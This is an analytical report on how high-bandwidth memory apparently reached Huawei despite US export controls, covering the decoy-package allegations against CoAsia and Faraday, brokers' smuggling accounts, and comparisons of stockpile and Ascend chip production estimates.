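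TechRadar argues that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. On that reading, a decoy processor never qualified for the exclusion, and anyone who shipped one to China without a licence broke the rule. But Patel and colleagues called such shipments "technically allowed", and Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* questions whether something technically legal is smuggling. TechRadar's argument is stronger because it starts from the text of the exclusion. However, the text sets no number for "dominant function", while a processor's performance score is easy to check, so a freight agent with a data sheet for a slow but working processor has little reason to ask whether anybody wants it.

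The agency's exception for slower HBM includes a safeguard against diversion during packaging. It applies to packaging plants that are Chinese-owned or have their headquarters outside a list of friendly countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, such a plant must return the finished packages to the exporter, who then delivers them to the purchaser. The exporter can therefore compare the number of packages with the number of stacks it supplied. The check ends with delivery, so a buyer who wants only the memory can remove it afterward.

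### CoAsia, Faraday and the first allegation

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues accused several companies of using this gap. They wrote that CoAsia Electronics, which they described as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was shipping HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese firm that designs chips to order. They said Faraday had the packaging company SPIL join the memory to a cheap 16 nm logic die, then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory stacks. As evidence, they cited CoAsia's revenue, which they said had "exploded since 2025, right after these export controls came into force". They did not name a Chinese buyer or describe any package that had been opened.

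CoAsia's revenue is weak evidence by itself, because the only distributor of a product earns more whenever sales of that product rise, including lawful sales in Taiwan. The timing is slightly more informative. If the 7 million stacks of December 2024 had passed through CoAsia, its revenue should have jumped that month. A rise that began in 2025 fits the SemiAnalysis account that Samsung sold the December stacks directly and that the distributor's business grew once bare stacks were off the market.

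The timing also fits a lawful explanation. Under the controls, a Chinese company with a genuine, modest chip that used HBM could no longer freely buy the memory stacks and have them packaged in China. It could still order the finished chip from a foreign firm that bought the memory and arranged the packaging. The controls therefore created new business for firms like Faraday, and some of it may have been legitimate.

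Faraday's accounts contain more detail. Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025) and the summaries that Quartr and Quartr published for the quarters on either side give these figures, in millions of New Taiwan dollars (NT$):

| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 2,953 | 42.8% | about 1,264 | 236 to 249 |
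| January to March 2025 | 7,438 | 20.3% | 1,508 | 352 |
| April to June 2025 | 4,512 | 24.2% | about 1,092 | 36 |

Faraday's revenue rose by about NT$4.5 billion in the first quarter after the controls, but its gross profit rose by only about NT$244 million, or roughly 5% of the additional revenue. In the previous quarter, gross profit was 43% of revenue. Accounts look like this when a company buys an expensive component, such as HBM, and passes it on at close to cost. The figures therefore support the claim that Faraday handled a lot of memory, or something similarly expensive, in early 2025. They don't show whether the product was a decoy or a genuine processor with HBM beside it, because both would appear in the accounts in the same way.

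Faraday attributed the growth to mass production and advanced packaging, and it had forecast such growth before anyone accused it. Taipei Times (2024) reported in April that Faraday expected AI work to bring in a high single-digit percentage of that year's revenue, with faster growth in 2025 as more AI chips went into mass production. Faraday had won its first AI project at the end of 2023. In October 2024, two months before the controls, Faraday Technology (2024) announced that a packaging platform it had developed with Kiwimoore, a maker of interconnect chips, had entered mass production. Faraday's work on the platform included bringing together compute dies and HBM from several manufacturers.

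The forecast explains the direction of the change better than its size. Less than 10% of Faraday's 2024 revenue is less than NT$1.1 billion for the whole year, and the increase in the first quarter of 2025 alone was about four times that. One or two large orders could produce such a jump at a company of Faraday's size. The summaries do not name Faraday's customers, who would know what any such orders were for.

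TechRadar reports that Faraday denied breaching export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. The article includes no reply from CoAsia. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." That claim is too strong, since the workshops that The Information's sources later described reportedly recover some stacks, though they ruin many. This does not show whether buyers recovered any from Faraday's packages, and neither does the denial of ties to Huawei. A firm could sell to another Chinese company without knowing where the memory went next, as TSMC says it did with Sophgo's dies.

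A better test would be to look for the processors. If the chip is real and sells in quantity, there should be circuit boards, software and customers that use it, and an investigator could ask Faraday's buyers to show one working. Discarded logic dies and a product name known only from export paperwork would suggest a decoy.

By September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that the flow had stopped. They credited their own reports of the scheme, which they said they had made privately in late January and publicly later. Their evidence was again revenue, which they said had returned to normal. Faraday's revenue fell by 39% in the second quarter of 2025, but it was still 53% higher than in the last quarter of 2024, and its gross margin was about half what it had been a year earlier. Taiwanese listed companies publish their revenue every month, so SemiAnalysis may have seen a further fall over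 the summer. These figures fit either an abandoned scheme or a large legitimate order that was nearly complete.

### Official action since the allegation

No government appears to have announced an inquiry into CoAsia, Faraday or SPIL. In February 2026, ten months after the allegation, AI Frontiers was still urging the Bureau of Industry and Security to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean firms had knowingly supplied memory in lightly assembled products. TechRadar's November 2026 account of the affair mentions no inquiry. The bureau could be investigating in private, as it did with TSMC for months before Reuters found out. AI Frontiers also describes the bureau as short of staff and money, so the lack of an announced inquiry is not evidence that the firms did nothing wrong.

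On 14 June 2025, two months after the allegation, Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list, as TechInsights' *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC* (2025) reports. The listing gives the Taiwanese authorities their own legal grounds for acting against a company that supplies Huawei, but it does not accuse any company of doing so.

An official investigation can establish more than public allegations, as a criminal case about complete servers shows. The Associated Press reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from the server maker Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China. The prosecutors say some defendants set up a company in Japan through which eight servers were exported, and some created fake websites to get around the restrictions. A court has yet to test these claims, but they include defendants,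 a quantity and a route that it can check, while no public allegation about memory has included all three.

### The Information's smugglers and brokers

In early November 2026, The Information published the fullest account so far of memory entering China after the controls. *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reports that packaging HBM with decoy processors "has begun to catch on among smugglers". Its reporters talked to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people who know Huawei's supply chain, according to *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026). One smuggler owns a chip design firm, which gives him a reason to order large amounts of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, though the firm's processors are too weak for any data centre to want. Packaging firms in several Asian countries join the memory to the processors, and the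 packages go to Hong Kong declared as processors. Workshops on the mainland then remove the memory.

The method is close to the one that Patel and colleagues described a year and a half earlier, but the similarity does little to confirm either report. The reports agree on little else. The 2025 allegation concerned HBM2E and named three companies, while The Information's account concerns the newer HBM3E and names none. The 2025 article was also public, so a broker or smuggler who talked to The Information could have read it. At most, the new account shows that several people in the trade describe the decoy method as a working business, including one who says he runs it.

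TechRadar objected that the report came with "no shipment volumes, seizures, company names, or failure-rate figures attached". That is fair, and The Information itself says the full extent of the smuggling is unclear. Without a volume, readers can't tell whether the report describes a few thousand stacks a year or a few million. Nobody can look up the design firm's accounts, as outsiders could with Faraday's, because the report doesn't name the firm. A seizure would have been the most useful addition, because a laboratory could have opened the seized packages and used the dates on the memory inside to tell when Samsung or SK Hynix made it.

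The sources also differ in what they can know and what they stand to gain. A smuggler knows his own route firsthand, but anonymity lets him exaggerate without risk. A broker profits when buyers believe memory is scarce. Huawei's customers are the most useful sources on what Huawei told them, though they may know little about how the memory crossed the border.

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one HBM3E unit had cost several hundred dollars a year earlier and now cost about $4,000. At that price, the memory for an accelerator with eight stacks would cost $32,000. A rise of this size means that demand for smuggled HBM3E grew much faster than supply, but it does not show how much was sold, since a few desperate buyers can push up the price even when volumes are small. Part of the increase is also unrelated to smuggling. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that DRAM costs rose by 50%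 in the last quarter of 2025, as manufacturers moved production to HBM for the AI industry.

The price a year earlier, several hundred dollars, was not far above what a legitimate buyer might have paid, which suggests that the controls added little to the cost of getting HBM3E into China in late 2025. Smugglers may have found it easy to bring in, or few Chinese buyers may have wanted it, since Huawei's chips at the time used HBM2E. The broker did not give a price series for HBM2E, which would be more relevant to the 910C.

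The Information also reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find it themselves. The reason given is that Chinese manufacturers cannot make enough HBM. A supplier short of memory has good reason to warn its customers early and to ask the best-connected ones for help. TechRadar adds that most of the smuggled HBM3E goes to Huawei's customers, which fits the claim but comes from the same report. Huawei's plans could also change before the chip ships.

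If Huawei does go ahead with having customers supply their own memory, investigators will find the memory harder to trace. Dozens of internet companies and data-centre operators might each buy a few thousand stacks from different brokers, and the purchases would no longer pass through Huawei or a shell company acting for it. A teardown laboratory could still look for a pattern. Packages from one production run would normally hold memory from one or two large deliveries, whereas the maker and date of customer-supplied memory would vary from one customer to the next. The arrangement would not change the suppliers' legal position under the 2020 rule.

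### Whether the rule has changed

The wording that made decoy packages attractive seems to have survived until at least early November 2026, when TechRadar and Tom's Hardware described the gap as open. The Bureau of Industry and Security has tightened the rules around it several times. In January 2025 it amended the same entry of the control list, but the change concerned the processor (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A cheap 16 nm die falls under the presumption that this rule created for foundries, but a processor designed to be weak can easily stay below the limit of 30 billion transistors. A die from an older process does not fall under the presumption.

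A licensing change in January 2026 did take attached memory into account. The agency now decides case by case whether to license exports of certain advanced chips from the United States to China, and the law firm Baker McKenzie advises applicants to prepare for US laboratory tests of the memory in the package as well as the processor's performance. But only chips that need a licence go through this review, and the makers of a decoy keep its processor slow so that the chip appears not to need one.

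The December 2024 rule also added eight "red flags", warning signs that oblige a seller to ask more questions before shipping. In February 2026, AI Frontiers was still calling for a red flag on orders of HBM in packages that make it easy to remove. This would put the duty to ask questions on the firms that can see the problem most easily. A packaging company knows how firmly it has attached a stack, and a memory maker can ask why a small design firm with a slow processor needs its fastest product.

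The foundry rules of November 2026 close part of the gap. They bar HBM even in the older-process chips that TSMC can still make for the affected Chinese customers, so those customers could no longer use TSMC to make a decoy. A firm that Chinese owners do not control might still be able to. The smuggler in The Information's account may run such a firm, but the smuggler's nationality and company remain unknown.

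## Estimates of the stockpile and of how many chips it could build

Since early 2025, Huawei has had to build its Ascend chips mainly from foreign parts already in China, plus whatever SMIC, Chinese memory makers and smugglers could add. Policy analysts have tried to estimate how many chips that allows. According to Huawei's specifications, a standard 910B needs one logic die and four 16 GB memory stacks, and a 910C needs twice that. Teardowns show that TSMC made the dies in the opened chips and that Samsung and SK Hynix made the memory in the 910Cs. Analysts rely on unnamed sources and assumptions for how many parts Huawei had, how many went to other Chinese companies and how many chips failed in packaging.

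### The TSMC dies

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that the 2.9 million dies Huawei obtained through Sophgo were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025. These totals are possible only if no chip fails, because 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs would use all 2.9 million dies.

In practice many chips fail, because one bad connection in a package can ruin all the parts in it. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025) cites industry sources who put the survival rate at roughly 75%. At that rate, the dies for 1.05 million 910Cs would yield about 790,000 working chips.

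Government officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei now had them all. That would be enough for 1 million 910Cs, or 750,000 after packaging losses. For comparison, CSIS notes that Nvidia reportedly shipped 1 million H20 processors, which were designed for the Chinese market, to China in 2024.

"More than 2 million" is compatible with 2.9 million, and the officials may have had better information, since they could ask TSMC for its delivery records. Patel and colleagues do not explain their count, but it fits their estimate that Huawei paid about $500 million for the wafers. At a commonly quoted price of around $10,000 per 7 nm wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. CSIS calculates that a wafer holds roughly 80 dies of this size, which gives 4 million dies, and 2.9 million good ones would mean a yield of about 73%. That is plausible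 for TSMC, particularly since Huawei can sell dies with some faulty cores switched off. But the die count may have been calculated from the cost estimate, or the reverse, so their agreement does not confirm either.

### The memory stacks

Patel and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for memory. They divide China's 13 million foreign HBM stacks by the eight in each 910C, which gives about 1.6 million chips, or 1.2 million at a survival rate of 75%. Both figures assume that Huawei received every stack and used none in 910Bs.

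Each Ascend die in a standard 910B or a 910C needs four memory stacks. The 2.9 million TSMC dies would therefore take 11.6 million stacks, slightly fewer than the 13 million in China. If Huawei received only 80% of those stacks, or 10.4 million, about 300,000 TSMC dies and all of SMIC's dies would be left without memory.

CSIS does not give a number of stacks. Its industry sources said that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a full year of production, by the company's internal expectations. How much memory that means depends on how many chips Huawei expected to make. Patel and colleagues later put 2025 production at 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, which would need 5.8 million stacks, or 7.8 million if a quarter of the packages failed. Because the sources said "at least" a year, their account is as consistent with 13 million stacks as with 8 million.

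### Epoch AI's calculation for 2026

In its 2026 study of Huawei's production, Epoch AI estimated in six steps how much of this memory was left at the start of the year.

| Step | Calculation | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign HBM in China | 13 million stacks × 16 GB | 208 million GB | The count also given by Patel and colleagues |
| Huawei's share | 80% of 208 million GB | 166 million GB | Assumption |
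| Memory in finished chips, late 2024 and 2025 | 300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB | 97 million GB | Production estimates, Huawei's specifications |
| Memory used, including failed packages | 97 million GB ÷ 0.8 | 122 million GB | Assumed packaging yield of 80% |
| Memory left for 2026 | 166.4 − 121.6 million GB | 45 million GB | Subtraction |
| 910Cs it can make | 45 million GB ÷ 128 GB × 0.8 | 280,000 | Same yield |

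The stockpiled memory was largely HBM2E in 16 GB stacks. Epoch AI argues that these stacks do not suit the newer Ascend 950DT, which needs larger and faster ones, so Huawei would use them to build more 910Cs. TechInsights found Samsung HBM2E in the 910C, so the memory works in that chip. No teardown supports the 13 million figure, the 80% share or the assumed yield, although the yield is close to the 75% that industry sources gave CSIS.

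The result is a fairly small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so a modest change in either has a big effect. If Huawei had received 60% of the memory instead of 80%, its share would be 125 million GB. Subtracting the 122 million GB it used would leave 3 million GB, enough for only 20,000 910Cs, 93% fewer than with an 80% share. With a share below about 58%, Huawei could not even have made the chips that Epoch AI says it made in 2024 and 2025.

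The six steps reduce to one formula:

910Cs left for 2026 = (share × yield × 208 million GB − 97 million GB) ÷ 128 GB

The estimate depends on the share multiplied by the yield, so the same percentage error in either has the same effect. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | 910Cs left for 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 280,000 |
| Huawei received 60% of the memory | 20,000 |
| Huawei received 70% | 150,000 |
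| Huawei received all of it | 540,000 |
| Packaging yield of 75% | 215,000 |
| All 910Bs and 910Cs from 2024 and 2025 used this memory | 90,000 |
| Huawei made 300,000 910Cs instead of 610,000 | 590,000 |

The amount of foreign memory that other Chinese chip designers used is a partial check on Huawei's share. Cambricon, a Beijing company, is among the larger ones. Its Siyuan 590 processor carries 80 GB of HBM, and Epoch AI estimates in the notes to its chip sales data that Cambricon sold about 25,000 of them in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. Those chips hold about 11 million GB. Including packaging losses, they used about 14 million GB, or 7% of the foreign memory in China. For Huawei's share to be as low as 60%, other companies such as Baidu and Alibaba would have had to take about 70 million GB between them, or Cambricon would have had to keep a large reserve. Cambricon may have such a reserve,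 since it reportedly aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026. A share of 60% therefore looks low, but no published evidence shows that 80% is right.

The number of chips already made with the memory is also uncertain. Epoch AI subtracts 300,000 910Bs, but its sales data include about 600,000 for 2024 and 2025. The lower number makes sense if Huawei built the earlier 910Bs from memory that is not part of the 13 million stacks. But Patel and colleagues count all the HBM that China had obtained from abroad, including the 4.4 million stacks that Samsung shipped before December 2024, and Huawei had probably used some of those by then. If all production from the two years used memory from the 13 million, the remaining stacks would be enough for only 90,000 910Cs.

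### The memory smuggled in 2025

Epoch AI adds 150,000 910Cs to the 280,000 to allow for smuggling, for a 2026 total of 430,000. It bases this addition on the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, the two companies that SemiAnalysis accused of moving Samsung memory into China after the controls. It treats their revenue above a baseline as sales of smuggled memory, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. It then assumes that Huawei used this memory in 2025, which left an equal amount of the stockpile for 2026.

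With an 80% packaging yield, 150,000 910Cs need 24 million GB of memory. If that was 80% of what the smugglers brought in, they brought in 30 million GB, which would have cost $450 million at $15 per gigabyte. Faraday's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about NT$6 billion (roughly $185 million) higher than if it had stayed at its late-2024 level. The rest of the $450 million would have to come from later months or from CoAsia.

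In the scheme that Patel and colleagues described, CoAsia sold the memory to Faraday, which sold it on to Chinese buyers inside a package. Both companies would record the value of the same memory as revenue, so adding their revenue together would count it twice. Some of Faraday's extra revenue also paid for processors and packaging, and some or all of it may have come from legitimate orders.

The price is another weak point. Epoch AI's notes on chip sales give a normal range of $10 to $20 per gigabyte for HBM. The same revenue would correspond to 225,000 chips at $10 or 113,000 at $20. In the 2026 study, Epoch AI calls $15 "very conservative" when estimating what a much larger smuggling operation would cost in 2028. A low price is conservative there because it keeps the estimated cost down, but it raises the estimate when revenue is converted into a quantity of memory.

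Epoch AI's estimate also has a technical problem. Epoch assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E in both 2025 and 2026, yet it puts the 2025 portion into 910Cs, which are designed for HBM2E. HBM3 uses a different electrical interface, so a packaging plant can't simply substitute it, and TechInsights mentions only HBM2E in its public teardown results. The figure of 150,000 chips makes sense only if the smugglers brought in HBM2E in 2025, as Patel and colleagues had alleged.

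Epoch AI describes its smuggling figure as highly speculative and advises readers to treat it as a scenario. That warning applies even more to the 80,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build from memory smuggled in 2026. Stan reports that the Shenzhen broker charges about $4,000 for a 24 GB stack of HBM3E, or about $167 per gigabyte, which is 11 times the price Epoch AI assumes. A distributor in Taiwan would charge much less than a street dealer in Shenzhen, but if it charged more than Epoch AI assumes, the estimate would fall proportionately.

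### How many chips Huawei made

Huawei does not publish its Ascend production, so every figure for past years is an outside estimate. Epoch AI's sales notes compare estimates from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein and several news organisations. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a forecast by Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities. The lowest figure for 2025 comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, who gave it to Congress on 12 June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

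| Estimate by | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | 507,000, mostly 910B | 805,000 (152,000 910B and 653,000 910C) |
| Epoch AI | About 450,000 (400,000 910B and 50,000 910C) | About 800,000 (200,000 910B and 600,000 910C) |
| Bernstein | 450,000 910B | 700,000 (350,000 of each) |
| Mizuho | None given | 700,000, all 910 models |
| Bloomberg | None given | About 300,000 910C |
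| 36kr, a Chinese news site | About 400,000 910B | None given |
| Financial Times | 200,000 910B | None given |
| US Commerce Department | None given | 200,000 or fewer |

The two figures near 800,000 for 2025 are not independent, because Epoch AI compiles other people's estimates and follows SemiAnalysis for the 910C, where the SemiAnalysis estimate is much more detailed than the others. Estimates for the 910C range from about 300,000 to 653,000. That gap matters more than the totals suggest, because each 910C uses as many dies and as much memory as two 910Bs. A total of 800,000 is at the high end, but the Bernstein and Mizuho estimates were not far below it.

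According to TechNode's summary of the Mizuho forecast, SMIC makes the 910C with a yield of only about 30%, and this is the main limit on output. But every 910C whose dies have been publicly identified contained TSMC silicon. SMIC's poor yield would not have limited production of chips that Huawei was building from dies it already had.

Huawei also had enough TSMC dies for the higher estimates. If 50,000 of the 507,000 chips SemiAnalysis estimates for 2024 were 910Cs, its figures for the two years require about 2 million dies, or 2.7 million if a quarter of all packages failed. Huawei could therefore have made every chip in that estimate from TSMC dies alone. SemiAnalysis says SMIC did supply some dies, but the calculation helps explain why laboratories kept finding TSMC's.

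### Why the official figure is so low

Kessler told the hearing that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Capacity normally means what factories can make, so a government official might well leave out chips assembled from a foreign stockpile. Epoch AI suggests that the figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

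This explanation fits the logic dies fairly well. CSIS heard in late 2024 that SMIC was making about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month and that roughly 16 of the 80 Ascend dies on a wafer were fully functional. To finish 200,000 910Cs with a 75% packaging yield, Huawei would need about 533,000 dies, or 2,800 wafers a month, which is 14% of SMIC's 7 nm output. That share is reasonable because, according to Patel and colleagues, SMIC gave only a small part of its capacity to Ascend dies, as smaller phone processors made better business sense.

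The explanation does not work for the memory, because Chinese companies were making very little HBM in 2025 and a count of entirely Chinese chips would have been close to zero. If the 200,000 figure excludes any chips, it more likely covers those with Chinese logic dies and imported memory. Kessler may instead have had a lower estimate. He was answering lawmakers who feared that China was catching up, and a low number supported his case that export controls were working, although he warned them against "a false sense of security".

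Patel and colleagues reject the figure even as a measure of SMIC's output. They expected SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, and called the official number "significantly off the mark". In the same article, they also wrote that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascend chips that year with enough memory for all its dies. That is hard to reconcile with their estimate that SMIC's dies alone would be enough for almost 1.5 million. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what to count and partly about how well SMIC's factories were running, and a teardown of a few chips can't settle either question.

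### The shortage forecast for the end of 2025

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year and that, without more, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and the TSMC dies to last until about June 2026.

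By their own numbers, some memory should have been left over. The chips they counted for 2024 and 2025 contain about 8 million stacks, while China had obtained 13 million. Foreign memory could have run out on schedule only if the other 5 million had gone to other companies or been lost in packaging. If Huawei got 80% of the stacks and 80% of those survived packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, 8.3 million would have ended up in working Huawei chips, and the stockpile would have been almost empty by December 2025. The forecast is therefore reasonable, but it depends on the same untested assumptions as Epoch AI's model. That model has the stockpile lasting into 2026 mainly because it subtracts fewer 910Bs.

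Huawei did not plan for an immediate shortage. Later in September 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company intended to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025 (Gulf News carried the story as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). That would take 6 million stacks at an 80% yield, more than twice what Epoch AI thinks Huawei had left. But if Huawei made only 300,000 910Cs in 2025, Epoch AI's formula leaves enough memory for 590,000 more, almost the planned number. Bloomberg's two figures are therefore consistent with each other, and they imply that Huawei would use the stockpile more slowly and over a longer period than SemiAnalysis describes.

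Huawei was still selling the 910C in September 2026. Guancha's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, says that the price of a 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Some of these boards may have been made in 2025, and no public source gives the number of 910Cs assembled in 2026. But sales nine months after the predicted date make it unlikely that assembly stopped completely at the end of 2025.

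There were clear signs of memory scarcity by then. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributes the chipmakers' price rises to the soaring cost of HBM. Huawei had raised the indicated price of the upcoming 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% above its quotes two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). By November, Huawei was asking some customers to find their own memory.

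The prices are only a rough guide to HBM supply, however. The Ascend 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, a larger percentage increase than the 910C's, although Epoch AI believes that the 950PR does not use HBM. Strong demand for AI chips and a worldwide rise in memory prices would have pushed up all of Huawei's prices even if it had enough HBM in stock.

The 950PR is also the main reason why the predicted fall in output probably did not happen. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower kinds of memory as an alternative to HBM but considered them unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used such memory anyway. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, nearly twice its figure for 2025:

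| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Not HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, extended by smuggling in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Half of these chips, 750,000, need HBM. That is below the 1 million that Patel and colleagues said Huawei would not reach, but far above the 250,000 to 300,000 that they thought Chinese memory could support. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations. The match gives the estimate only limited support, because half of the total is a Huawei plan. In March, two insiders gave the target as about 750,000 950PRs, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026). Mass production had not begun by then, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* forecast full-scale shipments only in the second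 half of the year.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese memory are also in doubt. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. If none of those 950DTs appeared, Epoch AI's total would fall to 1.26 million, and the remaining 510,000 chips with HBM would all need stockpiled or smuggled memory.

Other analysts expect less from Huawei in 2026. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that puts Huawei's output at the computing power of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 processors. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips equal about 260,000 B300s, based on peak speed adjusted for arithmetic precision. Without the 430,000 910Cs, Epoch AI's figure would drop to about 156,000, just below the top of the institute's range. The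 foreign stockpile is therefore large enough to account for the difference between the two estimates, though it may not be the actual reason.

A laboratory could test the stockpile models by dating the memory in 910Cs assembled in the second half of 2026. If most of the stacks were finished by December 2024, Huawei was probably still using its old stock well after SemiAnalysis expected it to run out.

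## Where the memory in the Ascend 950 comes from

The Ascend 950, the successor to the 910C, is the first Ascend whose memory Huawei calls its own. Xu announced "two proprietary HBMs", HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, when he presented the chip in September 2025, but he did not say who would manufacture them. Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei also had not disclosed the production method, the packaging or the foundry for the processor.

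As of early December 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a teardown of a 950. TechInsights has announced results only for the older 910 family. The evidence so far consists of Huawei's specifications, a purported photograph, software tests and what outsiders know about the possible suppliers.

### One die, two memories

According to Xu, both versions of the 950 use the same logic die but are packaged with different memory. The 950PR is for recommendation systems and for prefill, when a language model processes its prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, when the model writes its answer and needs far more memory bandwidth.

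| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's planned release | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Huawei's name for the memory | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 |
| Capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB, with a 96 GB version |
| Bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s in both versions |

Trade publications usually repeat the claim that the memory is Huawei's own. 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026) calls it self-developed, as does a report relayed by TrendForce. Peddie, in *Huawei’s Ascend 950 AI processor*, gives the same specifications and credits Huawei for them. None of these sources adds independent evidence for the claim.

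"Proprietary" also leaves open who made the memory. According to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, HBM depends on the DRAM dies, the base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging. Huawei could design the base die, buy DRAM from another company and still reasonably call the result its own. It describes its logic dies the same way, though TSMC made those in every 910B and 910C whose dies have been publicly identified.

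### Does the 950PR use HBM at all?

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably does not use HBM. It suggests that the chip's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which is cheaper and slower than HBM and which CXMT already makes in quantity. It bases this on the chip's bandwidth, the photograph and the shortage of Chinese HBM, but these are not equally convincing.

The bandwidth is the weakest evidence of which memory the 950PR uses, because it fits at least three kinds. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, which is low for a new AI chip. Its 1.6 TB/s is exactly what a 910B gets from four stacks of HBM2E. Epoch AI compares the 950PR with an Nvidia card that reaches the same bandwidth using GDDR7, a graphics memory. LPDDR could also reach it with about 1,500 data wires, each running at a typical 8.5 gigabits per second.

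Together, the capacity and bandwidth make leftover HBM2E unlikely. Four of the old 16 GB stacks would match the bandwidth but hold only 64 GB, while eight would hold 128 GB and supply twice the bandwidth. To match both figures, Huawei would have to run eight scarce stacks at half speed when it could use them in a 910C.

The photograph is better evidence, if it is real, though Epoch AI calls it "purported". Going by the parts' appearance, Epoch AI describes two compute dies in the middle, what look like input/output dies beside them, and large modules above and below that seem to be memory. Those modules sit too far from the compute dies to be standard HBM, whose wiring, as SemiAnalysis explains, is too dense for anything but an interposer. But a custom stack with its own memory controller might need fewer, faster wires and so could sit further away.

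The strongest argument is about supply. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, which would need 96 million GB of memory. Epoch AI estimates from its model that Huawei will have enough Chinese HBM that year for 240,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs, or 23 million GB, which is about a quarter of what the 950PRs alone would need. CXMT could easily make 96 million GB of ordinary DRAM. At the density that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for its memory, that would take about 36,000 wafers, or 54,000 if a third of the silicon were lost, and 54,000 is about a fifth of what CXMT can process in a month. If Huawei comes close to its target, most of the memory in its 950PRs cannot be Chinese HBM.

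Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, still treat the memory as HBM. When they tested a 950PR, Huawei's monitoring software listed 128 GB under HBM and nothing in a separate column for other memory. They also mention 950 variants with different HBM stack heights. However, the software label comes from Huawei, so it does not independently confirm what Xu had said. Their timing tests found two groups of cores that match two compute dies, which agrees with the photograph, but the published tests do not identify the type of memory.

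The shared logic die is a better argument for HBM. LPDDR and HBM need different interface circuits, so a die that works with both would have to carry two sets, unless the circuits were on the input/output dies. It would be simpler to give HiBL and HiZQ the same interface. Epoch AI allows for something in between, a custom memory that CXMT designed for Huawei without following an industry standard. That would fit the low cost that Xu advertised, the large volume and the shared die, and Huawei could still call it HBM. This is probably the best guess, and standard HBM is the least likely of the three.

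Even if the 950PR has no HBM, its memory could still be foreign-made. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all make LPDDR, and the December 2024 controls on HBM do not cover it. Selling it to Huawei would still require a US licence, but Ahmad and Wagner found recent Samsung memory in a Huawei phone that went on sale in late 2025. Thousands of Chinese companies have a legitimate use for ordinary memory, so an intermediary could supply it more easily than HBM.

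### Why the old stockpile does not fit the 950DT

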